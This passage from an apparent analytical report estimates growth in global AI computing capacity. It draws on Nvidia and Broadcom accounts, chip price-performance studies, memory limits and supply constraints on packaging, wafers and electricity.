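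The assumption about GB300s is already out of date. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recognised no sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, by the end of July, but Nvidia shipped Rubin racks in the following quarter. If Rubin brought in a tenth of the compute revenue and provided twice as much computing power per dollar, the central estimate would rise by 10%, to 5.6 million. Errors of this kind are largest just after a new generation arrives, when its sales are growing fast and its price is least certain.

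Revenue can also rise because a company charges more for the same chips. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8% in the quarter, up from 73.4% a year earlier, so production costs grew 1.9-fold while revenue doubled. Higher mark-ups therefore explain only a little of the growth. Gross margin wouldn't reveal the effect of more expensive components, though. If memory costs more and Nvidia raises its chip prices in proportion, its margin stays the same, but each dollar of revenue represents less computing power.

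### Why published growth rates differ

Epoch AI has published three growth rates for AI computing power that seem to conflict. In February 2025, it found that Nvidia's installed base had grown 2.3 times a year since 2019. In January 2026, it reported that the capacity of all major designers' chips had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You put growth at 2.5 times a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The choice of rate matters a lot to a forecaster because, over five years, the three rates multiply computing power by about 64, 390 and 98, respectively.

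The 2.3 figure is for growth in a stock, the chips in service at one company's customers, while the 3.3 and 2.5 figures are for growth in a flow, the computing power that all the tracked companies sell in a quarter. Epoch AI introduced the 3.3 as growth in total capacity but fitted the trend to quarterly sales. The next table compares stock and flow for Nvidia alone, using the data behind the first two estimates.

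| Year | Installed base at year end (H100-equivalents) | Growth over the year | Sales in fourth quarter (H100-equivalents) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.9 million | 2.6 times | 77,000 | |
| 2023 | 1.4 million | 1.7 times | 450,000 | 5.8 times |
| 2024 | 3.9 million | 2.7 times | 1,240,000 | 2.8 times |

Quarterly sales rose almost sixfold in 2023, but the installed base grew by only two-thirds because chips from earlier years still made up most of it. When sales growth slows, the installed base grows faster than sales for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed AI computing power tripled in 2025, while the amount added was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024.

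The February 2025 estimate probably makes the surge look too small as well. It divided Nvidia's revenue among chips according to their shares in a list of known AI computing clusters, which covered only about 20% of the total. It also assumed that the price of each chip fell by 30% a year. This method gives about twice as much added computing power as the later sales data for 2022, and about half as much for 2023. By the end of 2024 the two totals are close again. The cluster method gives 3.9 million H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's sales since 2022 add up to 4.7 million, or 3.5 million without the final quarter's chips, many of which were probably not yet running.

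The two flow estimates differ mainly in their starting year. Nvidia's sales barely grew during 2022, from 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter to 77,000 in the fourth. A trend that starts in 2022 averages that flat year with the sixfold jump of 2023 and the slower growth since, so it fits none of the three periods well. For a projection from late 2026, 2.5 times a year is the best starting point because it excludes the jump that followed ChatGPT. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Rubin.

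### Delivered, running and retired chips

AI Chip Sales counts chips that are ready to install, including some that don't yet have a building or a power connection. Epoch AI's installed-base estimate assumed three months between sale and first use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also allows for a lag of several months when it estimates which Nvidia chips OpenAI has.

If cumulative deliveries triple every year and each chip enters service three months after delivery, the chips in use today are those delivered at least three months ago, which make up 1 ÷ 3^0.25, or 76%, of all deliveries. With a six-month delay, the share falls to 58%.

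A constant delay between delivery and use does not change the growth rate, which is why Epoch AI got nearly the same trend with delays of one month and six months. Computing power in use grows more slowly if the delay lengthens. For example, if the delay rose from three months to six over a year in which deliveries tripled, it would grow only 2.3-fold. A shortage of electricity could therefore slow AI developers well before it showed in Nvidia's revenue.

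Retired chips have mattered much less so far. AI Chip Sales doesn't deduct them at all, while the installed-base estimate was based on an assumed average life of five years. That figure is a compromise between two different findings. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 Nvidia GPUs in a supercomputer and found an average of one failure per chip every 2.9 years. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) recorded 268 GPU failures in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or one failure per chip every nine years. Some of those failures were repairable, so chips may last longer than either interval.

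Epoch AI tried average chip lifespans of three years and nine years, and the growth rate stayed at 2.3 times a year because old chips are a small part of a stock that grows this fast. When the stock triples every year, chips more than three years old make up at most 1/27 of it, or 4%. If growth slowed to 30% a year, they could make up 46%, and a forecaster would need to know how long chips last. Forecasters would also need to know this for any long-range projection in which growth levels off.

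Smuggling affects estimates of where chips are more than estimates of how many exist. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total computing power. Nvidia would normally have sold these chips to a buyer elsewhere first, so its revenue already includes them, and adding them to a world total would count them twice. They matter for national estimates, such as the finding in Epoch AI's *AI chips* that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

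### Rival chips

Nvidia's accounts don't cover its rivals' chips, and each rival requires a different estimation method. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI uses the accounts of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. Broadcom's AI chip revenue in 2025 was almost exactly $20 billion. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom processors, of which Google probably paid about $12 billion.

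To convert the $12 billion into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of the components. It gets about $12,000 for a TPUv7, less than a third of the price of a GB300, although the two are nearly equal in 8-bit speed. Google pays Broadcom's margin, which is lower than Nvidia's, so comparing the companies by revenue would make Google's share of computing power look much too small.

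Estimates for Nvidia's rivals have needed large corrections. In January 2026 Epoch AI changed its assumptions about when Google had switched from one TPU generation to the next. This raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, but raised its estimate of their total computing power by 36%. For Amazon, Epoch AI had inferred from satellite images and company statements about two large data centres that about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips existed. Amazon then disclosed a figure of 1.4 million.

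AMD reports sales of its AI chips together with those of its ordinary server processors, so outsiders have to guess the split from a few company statements, such as one that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates for Huawei and gets about 800,000 chips for 2025. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, though it may have covered only chips made entirely within China.

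The next table compares the third quarter of 2024 with the third quarter of 2025, the latest for which Epoch AI's January 2026 data are complete. The Amazon row uses the corrected total, spread evenly over the quarters. Figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Designer | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Growth | Share in Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 0.83 | 2.37 | 2.9 times | 64% |
| Google | 0.18 | 0.80 | 4.4 times | 21% |
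| Amazon | 0.10 | 0.22 | 2.2 times | 6% |
| AMD | 0.17 | 0.20 | 1.2 times | 5% |
| Huawei | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.9 times | 4% |
| Total | 1.33 | 3.72 | 2.8 times | |

The table leaves out Meta, Microsoft, Intel, several start-ups and the Chinese designer Cambricon, whose sales of about 110,000 chips in 2025 come to less than 30,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the designers it doesn't track account for less than 10% of the world's stock, but that group may be growing. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom recently started shipping OpenAI's first custom chips.

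Google has gained on Nvidia since then. Venkat Somala and Josh You estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Shipments rose 65% from the previous quarter, and their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because more of the chips were a faster type. That is about 40% of the central estimate for Nvidia's quarter to October, up from 34% a year earlier.

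Epoch AI notes that comparisons in H100-equivalents are most accurate for training, because running a finished model depends more on memory and on the links between chips. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so a count of H100-equivalents would have understated the growth.

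### Using Nvidia alone

Nvidia's sales used to track the growth of the whole market closely. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, its sales of computing power grew by a factor of 2.9, while total sales grew by a factor of 2.8. An estimate of market growth based only on Nvidia's accounts would have been off by a few percent, well within the error of the price estimates. An estimate of the market's size would have required multiplying Nvidia's figure by about 1.6.

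Nvidia's accounts are now a poor guide to growth in AI computing power over shorter periods. Its revenue rose by 20% between the quarters ending in July and October 2026. If its sales of computing power rose at the same rate, they went from about 4.2 million H100-equivalents to 5.1 million. With TPUs included, the rise is from 5.2 million to 7.1 million, or about 35%. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also say the jump in TPU shipments helped sustain the growth of the world total.

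A forecaster estimating the world total should now use Broadcom's accounts as well as Nvidia's. On the 2025 figures, Nvidia's and Google's chips together made up 85% of the computing power sold, and most of the rest came from companies whose chip sales outsiders can estimate only roughly. One good quarter for Google doesn't establish a trend, however, and TPU output can be uneven because production switches quickly from one generation to the next.

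## Measuring how much computing a dollar buys

The computing power sold each year grows because customers spend more and because price-performance improves. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar spent on chips buys, adjusted for inflation. According to Epoch AI's sales data, spending on AI chips rose by 56% between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025 and the average dollar bought 81% more speed, so the total computing power sold rose 2.8-fold.

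Forecasters need to project spending and price-performance (how much computing a dollar buys) separately because they have different limits. Spending depends on what investors and customers are willing to pay, while price-performance depends on engineering and on chip companies' profit margins.

The amount of computing a dollar buys is a chip's speed divided by its price. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second and cost about $26,000 in 2025, so a dollar bought about 76 billion operations per second. The trend is harder to measure because it depends on which number format, prices and chips are used.

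### Choosing a format, a price and a set of chips

Nvidia's specifications for the V100 of 2017 and the A100 of 2020 show how much the format matters. Speeds are in trillions of FLOP/s.

| Arithmetic | V100 | A100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary circuits | 15.7 | 19.5 | 1.2 times |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 125 | 312 | 2.5 times |
| 32-bit, fastest circuits available | 15.7 | 156 | 9.9 times |

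The gain in the last row is so large because the A100's matrix units accept 32-bit numbers (after rounding them) and the V100's do not. All three gains are correct, but a forecaster who extrapolated from the last one would mistake a one-time design change for a trend.

"Price" can mean the launch price, the price customers later paid, the amount a company pays to have its own chip made, or the cost of renting a chip by the hour. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. The lower price improved the chip's price-performance by 15%, a gain that would not appear in a study based on launch prices. Epoch AI notes that chip prices also exclude servers, networking and buildings, which add substantially to the cost of a working AI computer.

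Estimates of computing per dollar depend on whether a study includes gaming cards and whether it counts every model equally or gives more weight to those that sold well.

### Three studies

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI analysed 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had released between 2006 and 2021, including many gaming cards. They found that 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For 26 GPU models used in well-known machine learning papers, the doubling time was 2.07 years. They suspected that this faster rate partly reflected laboratories choosing better chips over time, and recommended using about 2.5 years. Among the chips with the best price-performance in each month, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.95 years.

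Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied only Nvidia's data centre chips, 102 of them from 2007 to 2025. Peak speed doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years in 32-bit. But launch prices doubled about every five years, so speed per dollar grew more slowly, by 40.8% a year in 16-bit and 31.3% in 32-bit. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second, grew by only 7.8% a year per dollar.

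In August 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that the performance per dollar of the AI chips customers bought grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, it added up the computing speed of all the units sold of 24 types of AI chip and divided by the total spent on them. It measured speed in operations multiplied by bits.

| Study | Chips | Speed measure | Growth per dollar per year | Doubling time |
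|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.46 years |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 26 machine learning GPUs | 32-bit | 40% | 2.07 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI | 24 AI chips by spending, 2023–2025 | Operations × bits | 49% | 1.7 years |

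These results are closer than they look. The two broad 32-bit estimates differ by only two percentage points, although one includes gaming cards and the other doesn't. The 16-bit rate is higher partly because its data switch formats. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. If the switch to 16 bits doubled the speed, it added about 4% a year over the 18 years of data.

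Inflation explains some of the remaining gap. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation, and without that adjustment Epoch AI's figure falls from 49% to 45%. The GB300's unusually high 4-bit speed explains more of it. Using the GB300's 8-bit speed instead, with the other chips unchanged, lowers Epoch AI's fitted growth to about 40% a year.

Growth of 30% to 40% a year is therefore probably a better guide than 49% for forecasts that hold the number format fixed. The choice has a moderate effect, since over five years price-performance rises 4.5-fold at 35% a year and 7.3-fold at 49%.

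### Why the gains come in steps

A chip's peak speed doesn't change after its release, and its price usually changes slowly, so performance per dollar improves mostly when buyers switch to a new generation. The next table shows the switch from Hopper to Blackwell, using the spending figures in Epoch AI's data. The last column gives performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | H100 and H200 share of spending | Blackwell share of spending | Average performance per dollar |
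|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

Until mid-2024 the average grew by only 6% a year. Sales of the H20, the slowed-down chip for China, held it back slightly, since the H20 offered about a third as much speed per dollar as the H100. Then buyers switched to Blackwell, and the average roughly doubled within a year. By the end of 2025 few buyers were left to switch, and the average rose by just 2% in the last quarter.

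A single growth rate describes this pattern poorly. A trend fitted to the quarters from the start of 2024 grows about 83% a year, compared with 49% for one fitted to the full three years. Growth between the first and last quarters was lower still, at 40% a year. The three-year trend is steeper than that because it starts about 22% below the actual figure for early 2023.

The three years also include only one complete change of chip generation, so the twelve quarters are closer to one observation than to twelve, and Epoch AI's range of 36% to 66% probably understates the uncertainty. A forecaster looking one year ahead would do better to ask which chips will be on sale and how quickly buyers will switch to them. An average rate makes more sense over ten years, which would include several generations.

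### Huang's law

Nvidia's chief executive has described a much faster trend, which journalists named "Huang's law". He originally described a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling about every 13 months. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found that this greatly overstated the progress in their data. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it relies on a few recent chips and mixes number formats, which makes progress look nearly twice as fast as they found.

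Huang's law also does not include price. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 is roughly 200 times as fast as its 2016 P100 but costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars, so speed per dollar rose about 37-fold. Over nine years, speed grew by 80% a year and speed per dollar by 49%.

In a 2023 talk at the Hot Chips conference, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, compared a chip from 2012 with the H100 and found that the speed at which a single chip runs neural networks had risen about 1,000-fold in ten years. He attributed the increase to four factors, which multiply to 1,000.

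| Source of gain | Gain over ten years | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 times | 32% |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5 times | 29% |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 times | 10% |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 7% |

The largest gain came from replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones. The area of a circuit that multiplies two numbers is roughly proportional to the square of their length in bits, so an 8-bit multiplier needs about a sixteenth of the area of a 32-bit one. Nvidia has since gone down to 4 bits, which allow only 16 different values. Only two halvings remain, to 2 bits and then 1. Each halving usually doubles a chip's speed, so these two could make chips at most four times faster, and only if models still worked well with such coarse numbers.

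**Specialised instructions.** A chip uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction as well as to do the arithmetic. Dally estimated that for simple instructions, this overhead was about 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. Matrix units, the first version of which did 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle, cut the overhead to about a fifth of the arithmetic's energy by doing much more arithmetic per instruction. Eliminating the remaining overhead would therefore save less than 20% of the total energy.

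**Sparsity.** Nvidia's recent chips can double their computing speed by skipping half of the multiplications if at least two of every four weights are zero. Developers first have to set that many weights to zero without damaging the model, so the speedup is not available for every task. They might be able to set more weights to zero, but each further doubling would require removing half of the remaining weights.

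Smaller transistors let a designer fit more circuits on the same area of silicon. Chip makers have been shrinking transistors for decades, but smaller transistors contributed only a factor of 2.5 to Dally's total.

The two largest sources of past gains therefore have the least room for further improvement. Suppose that over the ten years after the H100, manufacturing again contributes a factor of 2.5, number formats shrink from 8 bits to 2, and lower instruction overhead adds 20%. The total gain would be 12-fold, or 28% a year. Another doubling from sparsity would make it 24-fold. Engineers may find sources that aren't on Dally's list, but a forecaster who projects another 1,000-fold gain is assuming that they will find very large ones.

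Most of the speedup from Nvidia's 2022 H100 to its B300 came from smaller number formats and more silicon per chip. The B300, in the version for ordinary servers, does about 14,000 trillion operations per second in 4-bit numbers, which is seven times the H100's 8-bit speed and close to the pace of Huang's law. In 8-bit numbers it does about 4,500 trillion, only 2.3 times the H100's speed. The B300 also contains two large pieces of silicon, while the H100 has one, so 8-bit speed per piece rose by only about 14% in three years.

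### When transistors stop shrinking

Manufacturing gains will also run out if transistors can't get any smaller. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when this will happen, using data on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. Its model predicts a chip's speed from its transistor size and number of processing cores. The paper then extends both trends, assuming that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometres and will probably stop shrinking at a somewhat larger size.

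The median date for transistors to stop shrinking is 2030. Designers could still add cores after that by using fewer transistors for each one. Chips used for machine learning had at least about 2.4 million transistors per core, while the lowest figure for any GPU in the data was 600,000. The median date for reaching the limit on transistors per core is 2033, and the model's forecast is that progress will stop between 2027 and 2035.

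The predicted ceiling is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary circuits. An H100 does about 6.7 × 10¹³ by that measure, so the ceiling is 1.5 to 15 times higher. But the model leaves out matrix units, which now do most of the arithmetic in AI, and chips with stacked layers of circuits. The model is therefore more useful for estimating when one source of progress will end than for predicting the speed of the fastest possible AI chip.

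Price-performance could keep improving after transistors stop shrinking. Chip makers could get better at producing a design that no longer changes, and their factories would need less new equipment. Prices could also fall for reasons unrelated to technology.

### Price and production cost

Nvidia's gross margin is close to 75%, so production costs account for only about a quarter of what it charges. If competition pushed the margin down to 50%, the price of the same chip would halve and price-performance would double. That equals 1.7 years of progress at Epoch AI's rate, without any technical progress. The gain would happen only once. Nvidia also pays for research out of its margin, so it can't sell chips at production cost for long.

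Rising profit margins can also hide technical progress. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 72.7% in fiscal 2024, up from 56.9% in fiscal 2023. For a product with the same production cost, that means a 58% higher price. Some of the increase came from a shift in sales from gaming cards toward AI chips, so it doesn't measure price increases alone. Still, buyers clearly did not receive the full benefit of any fall in production costs that year.

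Google's TPU v6e shows how much the definition of price matters. The TPU's price is what Google pays its suppliers, while the prices of Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's full margin. Using these prices, Epoch AI estimates that the TPU provides 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and that Nvidia's newer GB300 provides 2.3 times as much as an H100. Valued at its estimated production cost of $6,400, Nvidia's GB200 would provide about 10 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its market price. The TPU's advantage therefore seems to reflect Nvidia's margin more than better engineering.

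Epoch AI plans to measure the price-performance of TPUs using the average price that all TPU customers pay, including outside buyers such as Anthropic. If those buyers pay more than Google does, measured price-performance will fall as Google sells more TPUs to them, even though the chips are the same.

A chip shortage could keep prices from falling even when chips get cheaper to make, because Nvidia would have little reason to pass on the savings. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

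Rental prices can rise sooner than purchase prices when chips become scarce, because renters compete for chips that are already installed. The purchase price of a $26,000 H100, spread over four years of continuous use, comes to about $0.74 an hour. The rent also has to cover electricity, the building and the owner's profit, and the profit can change quickly. If the rent rose from $2.00 to $2.50 an hour, a renter would get 20% less computing per dollar from the same chip. Forecasts therefore need different price trends for a start-up that rents its chips and a company that buys them.

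More expensive components could raise prices too. AI chips contain high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory stacked inside the chip's package. If this memory makes up half of the GB200's $6,400 production cost and its price doubles, the production cost rises to $9,600. If Nvidia passed on only the extra $3,200, a $37,000 chip would cost 9% more, which would undo two or three months of progress at 49% a year. If it kept the same percentage margin, the chip would cost 50% more, which would undo a full year of progress.

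### Memory and running models

Peak FLOP/s is a reasonable measure for training, but it can be badly wrong for running a finished model. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 gigabytes, and a chip has to read all of it from memory to generate one token for one user. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second. At that rate the chip can generate at most about 48 tokens a second for that user, although its arithmetic units could handle about 14,000.

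Companies narrow this gap by serving many users at once, because the chip can then read each weight once and use it for all of them. But each conversation needs memory for its own intermediate results. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, which leaves 10 after loading the model. The H200 has the same peak speed but 141 gigabytes, which leaves 71. It can hold about seven times as many conversations, but it still counts as one H100-equivalent.

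AI agents make memory more important because they work through long tasks and must keep track of what they have done. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of companies that run models for customers. Their benchmark of these sessions includes some with more than a million tokens of context.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li used the index to find that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The ratio of these figures implies that each unit of 8-bit computing power could support 77% more agent work than a year earlier.

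Direct tests can show even larger differences between chips. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a system and counts how many agents the system can serve at once without becoming too slow. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an H200 system. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 57.5 agents per chip for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200, a ratio of 41, while the GB300's 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times the H200's.

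That ratio of 41 applies to one very large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at particular speed targets, so it shouldn't be used as a general measure of progress. The gap would likely be smaller for a smaller model, because a model as large as V4 Pro probably leaves an H200 system with little spare memory for sessions.

Memory bandwidth alone isn't a reliable substitute for FLOP/s either. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of Groq's chips, which have no high-bandwidth memory, so a count of that memory would miss them. They keep data on the processor itself and can move 150 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B200.

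The recent gains in running models also depart from the long-term trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed grew by 62% a year from 2007 to 2025, while memory bandwidth grew by only 23% a year. Over that period, a forecaster who relied on peak speed would have overestimated progress on tasks limited by memory. In the past year, that forecaster would have underestimated progress in running agents, because newer systems had much more memory and faster links between chips.

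## Projecting chip supply for the coming years

Most of the chips Nvidia will sell in 2027 depend on parts it has already ordered, so a forecaster can start from the company's guidance and commitments. Supply in later years, such as 2030, depends on factories, power plants and loans that don't exist yet, so the forecaster has to work out which of them will run short.

### Nvidia's guidance

Each quarter, Nvidia publishes a revenue forecast for the next quarter, known as guidance. For the quarter to January 2027, it expects revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is 12% more than in the previous quarter, but the January quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Revenue per week would rise by only 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. A projection that ignored the extra week would give growth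 of 59% a year instead of 18%.

Actual revenue will probably be higher, because Nvidia has been beating its guidance. The table shows three recent quarters. The first two guidance figures come from Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* and from Quiver Quantitative, and the third from Nvidia.

| Quarter to | Guidance ($ billion) | Result ($ billion) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 54.0 | 57.0 | +6% |
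| January 2026 | 65.0 | 68.1 | +5% |
| October 2026 | 108.0 | 115.8 | +7% |

If Nvidia beats its guidance by 6% again, revenue will be about $138 billion and weekly revenue will rise by 10%. But guidance can be much too high when demand drops suddenly. Nvidia's revenue was 18% below its original guidance of $2.70 billion for the quarter to January 2019 and 17% below its original guidance of $8.10 billion for the quarter to July 2022, around the ends of the two mining booms. A forecaster should therefore expect revenue to be slightly above guidance in most quarters and occasionally well below it.

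In August 2026 Nvidia also gave its first forecast for a full year ahead. Kress predicted that revenue would grow about 70% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028 (Nvidia, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). She said that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling, but that Nvidia couldn't get enough supply to meet them. Huang told analysts that everyone in the supply chain was "really running flat out" (Fortune, 2026). In November Kress raised the forecast to 75% (Wheatley, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, 2026).

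If Nvidia meets its guidance for January, its revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion, and 75% growth the following year will bring it to about $741 billion. To get there from $121 billion per 13 weeks, revenue would have to rise by about 18% every quarter and reach $234 billion in the quarter to January 2028, 94% more than a year earlier. If the January quarter beats guidance by the usual margin, 16% a quarter would be enough. Either way, Nvidia is forecasting that growth will speed up sharply after a slow winter.

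### Supply commitments

Nvidia's orders with its suppliers give some idea of whether the forecast is realistic. A wiki summary titled *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025* puts Nvidia's supply commitments at $50.3 billion on that date. They reached $119 billion by April 2026, $279 billion by July and $390 billion by October.

Nvidia (2026) breaks down the July total by fiscal year in its quarterly filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission: $92 billion for the rest of fiscal 2027, $87 billion for fiscal 2028, $88 billion for fiscal 2029 and $12 billion for later years. Most of these commitments were for memory and manufacturing capacity. Memory accounted for $160 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*).

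These figures are costs, so a forecaster must convert them into sales. In August, Nvidia expected a gross margin of 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, or about $27.50 of production costs for every $100 of revenue. At that ratio, $87 billion of supplies supports about $316 billion of revenue, less than half of the forecast. Nvidia then added $111 billion of commitments in the following quarter. If all of these were also for fiscal 2028, the total would support about $720 billion of revenue, close to the forecast. Some of the new commitments are surely for later years, but Nvidia also had $32 billion of inventory in July and had committed more for late 2026 than it seemed to need for that period's sales.

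The commitments therefore fit the forecast, but they don't confirm it independently, since Kress cited them as a reason for the company's confidence. They are also weak evidence of demand, because Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some agreements before it places firm orders, and it can lose money on the rest. In early 2025, for example, it took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 chips and parts after the US government began to require a licence to export the chips to China.

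### Rubin and the price of computing

Nvidia began production shipments of Rubin in August 2026. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports Rubin's revenue for the quarter to October, its first. The $20 billion was 19% of data centre revenue, close to the 20% that Nvidia had predicted and about twice the share assumed in the earlier estimate of 5.6 million H100-equivalents for the quarter. If Rubin does provide twice as much computing power per dollar as the GB300, the estimate rises to about 6 million.

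The computing power Nvidia sells in fiscal 2028 depends on both revenue and price-performance. With revenue up 75% and price-performance up 35%, Nvidia would sell about 2.4 times as much as the year before. If higher prices cancelled out the technical improvement, it would sell 1.75 times as much. If each dollar bought twice as much computing power on average, it would sell 3.5 times as much.

Price increases are likely to offset part of the improvement. Nvidia expects its gross margin to drop to 71% or 72% in the quarter to January because memory is so expensive, and then to recover slightly as its own price increases take effect. Nvidia is also selling more equipment besides GPUs. It says it can earn about $40 billion from each gigawatt of data centre capacity with Rubin, up from $25 billion with Blackwell and $18 billion with Hopper. The $40 billion includes ordinary processors, several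 types of networking and chips based on Groq's designs, which a forecaster has to subtract before counting GPUs.

### Memory and packaging

Making an AI chip requires processor silicon, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's supply of packaging and of memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor silicon. It concluded that packaging and memory had been the main bottlenecks that year.

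When AI already uses nearly all of a component, chip designers can't get much more of it by outbidding buyers outside AI, so suppliers have to expand production. Micron estimated that the market for high-bandwidth memory grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Nvidia's memory commitments in mid-2026 were $160 billion, more than four times the 2025 market, although they cover several years and may include other kinds of memory. Dollar figures also exaggerate growth in physical supply when prices are rising.

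Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. They can make more of it by converting production lines from ordinary memory, which is faster than building a factory but leaves less ordinary memory for other buyers. Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck at least until January 2028, and told investors that memory prices would rise further in 2027.

Packaging has a clearer physical measure. The table shows estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity for CoWoS, the type of packaging that most AI chips use.

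| End of year | Wafers per month | Growth (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |

If packaging capacity keeps growing 1.9-fold a year, each packaged wafer must provide about 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before for total AI computing power to grow 2.5-fold. Newer chips have achieved such gains partly by using larger packages, so fewer fit on each wafer. Packaging therefore doesn't rule out the current growth rate, but it would probably slow growth if TSMC's expansion slowed again.

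### Wafers

Processor silicon had far more room to grow in 2025. Most advanced wafers went into phones, computers and other products, and AI companies can usually pay more for a wafer than phone makers can. But AI chips would quickly use up that capacity at current growth rates.

Suppose total wafer capacity stays the same and AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. If speed per wafer doesn't improve, AI's share of capacity rises from 12% in 2025 to 30% in 2026 and 75% in 2027, and AI needs more than the entire supply in 2028. If speed per wafer improves by 35% a year, AI's share reaches 76% in 2028, and its demand exceeds the supply in 2029. If capacity also grows by 20% a year, that doesn't happen until 2030.

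Phone makers would not give up all their wafers, so shortages would begin earlier than these dates. A new leading-edge chip factory takes four or five years to build, so one approved today will add little supply before 2031. Wafers could therefore become the main limit on chip production just as memory and packaging become easier to get.

### Electricity

Dividing Nvidia's data centre revenue by its figures for revenue per gigawatt gives an estimate of how much power its new chips need. In the quarter to October, $20 billion of Rubin revenue at $40 billion per gigawatt comes to 0.5 gigawatts. The other $88 billion of data centre revenue, at Blackwell's $25 billion per gigawatt, comes to about 3.5 gigawatts. Customers therefore bought enough equipment that quarter for about 4 gigawatts of data centres.

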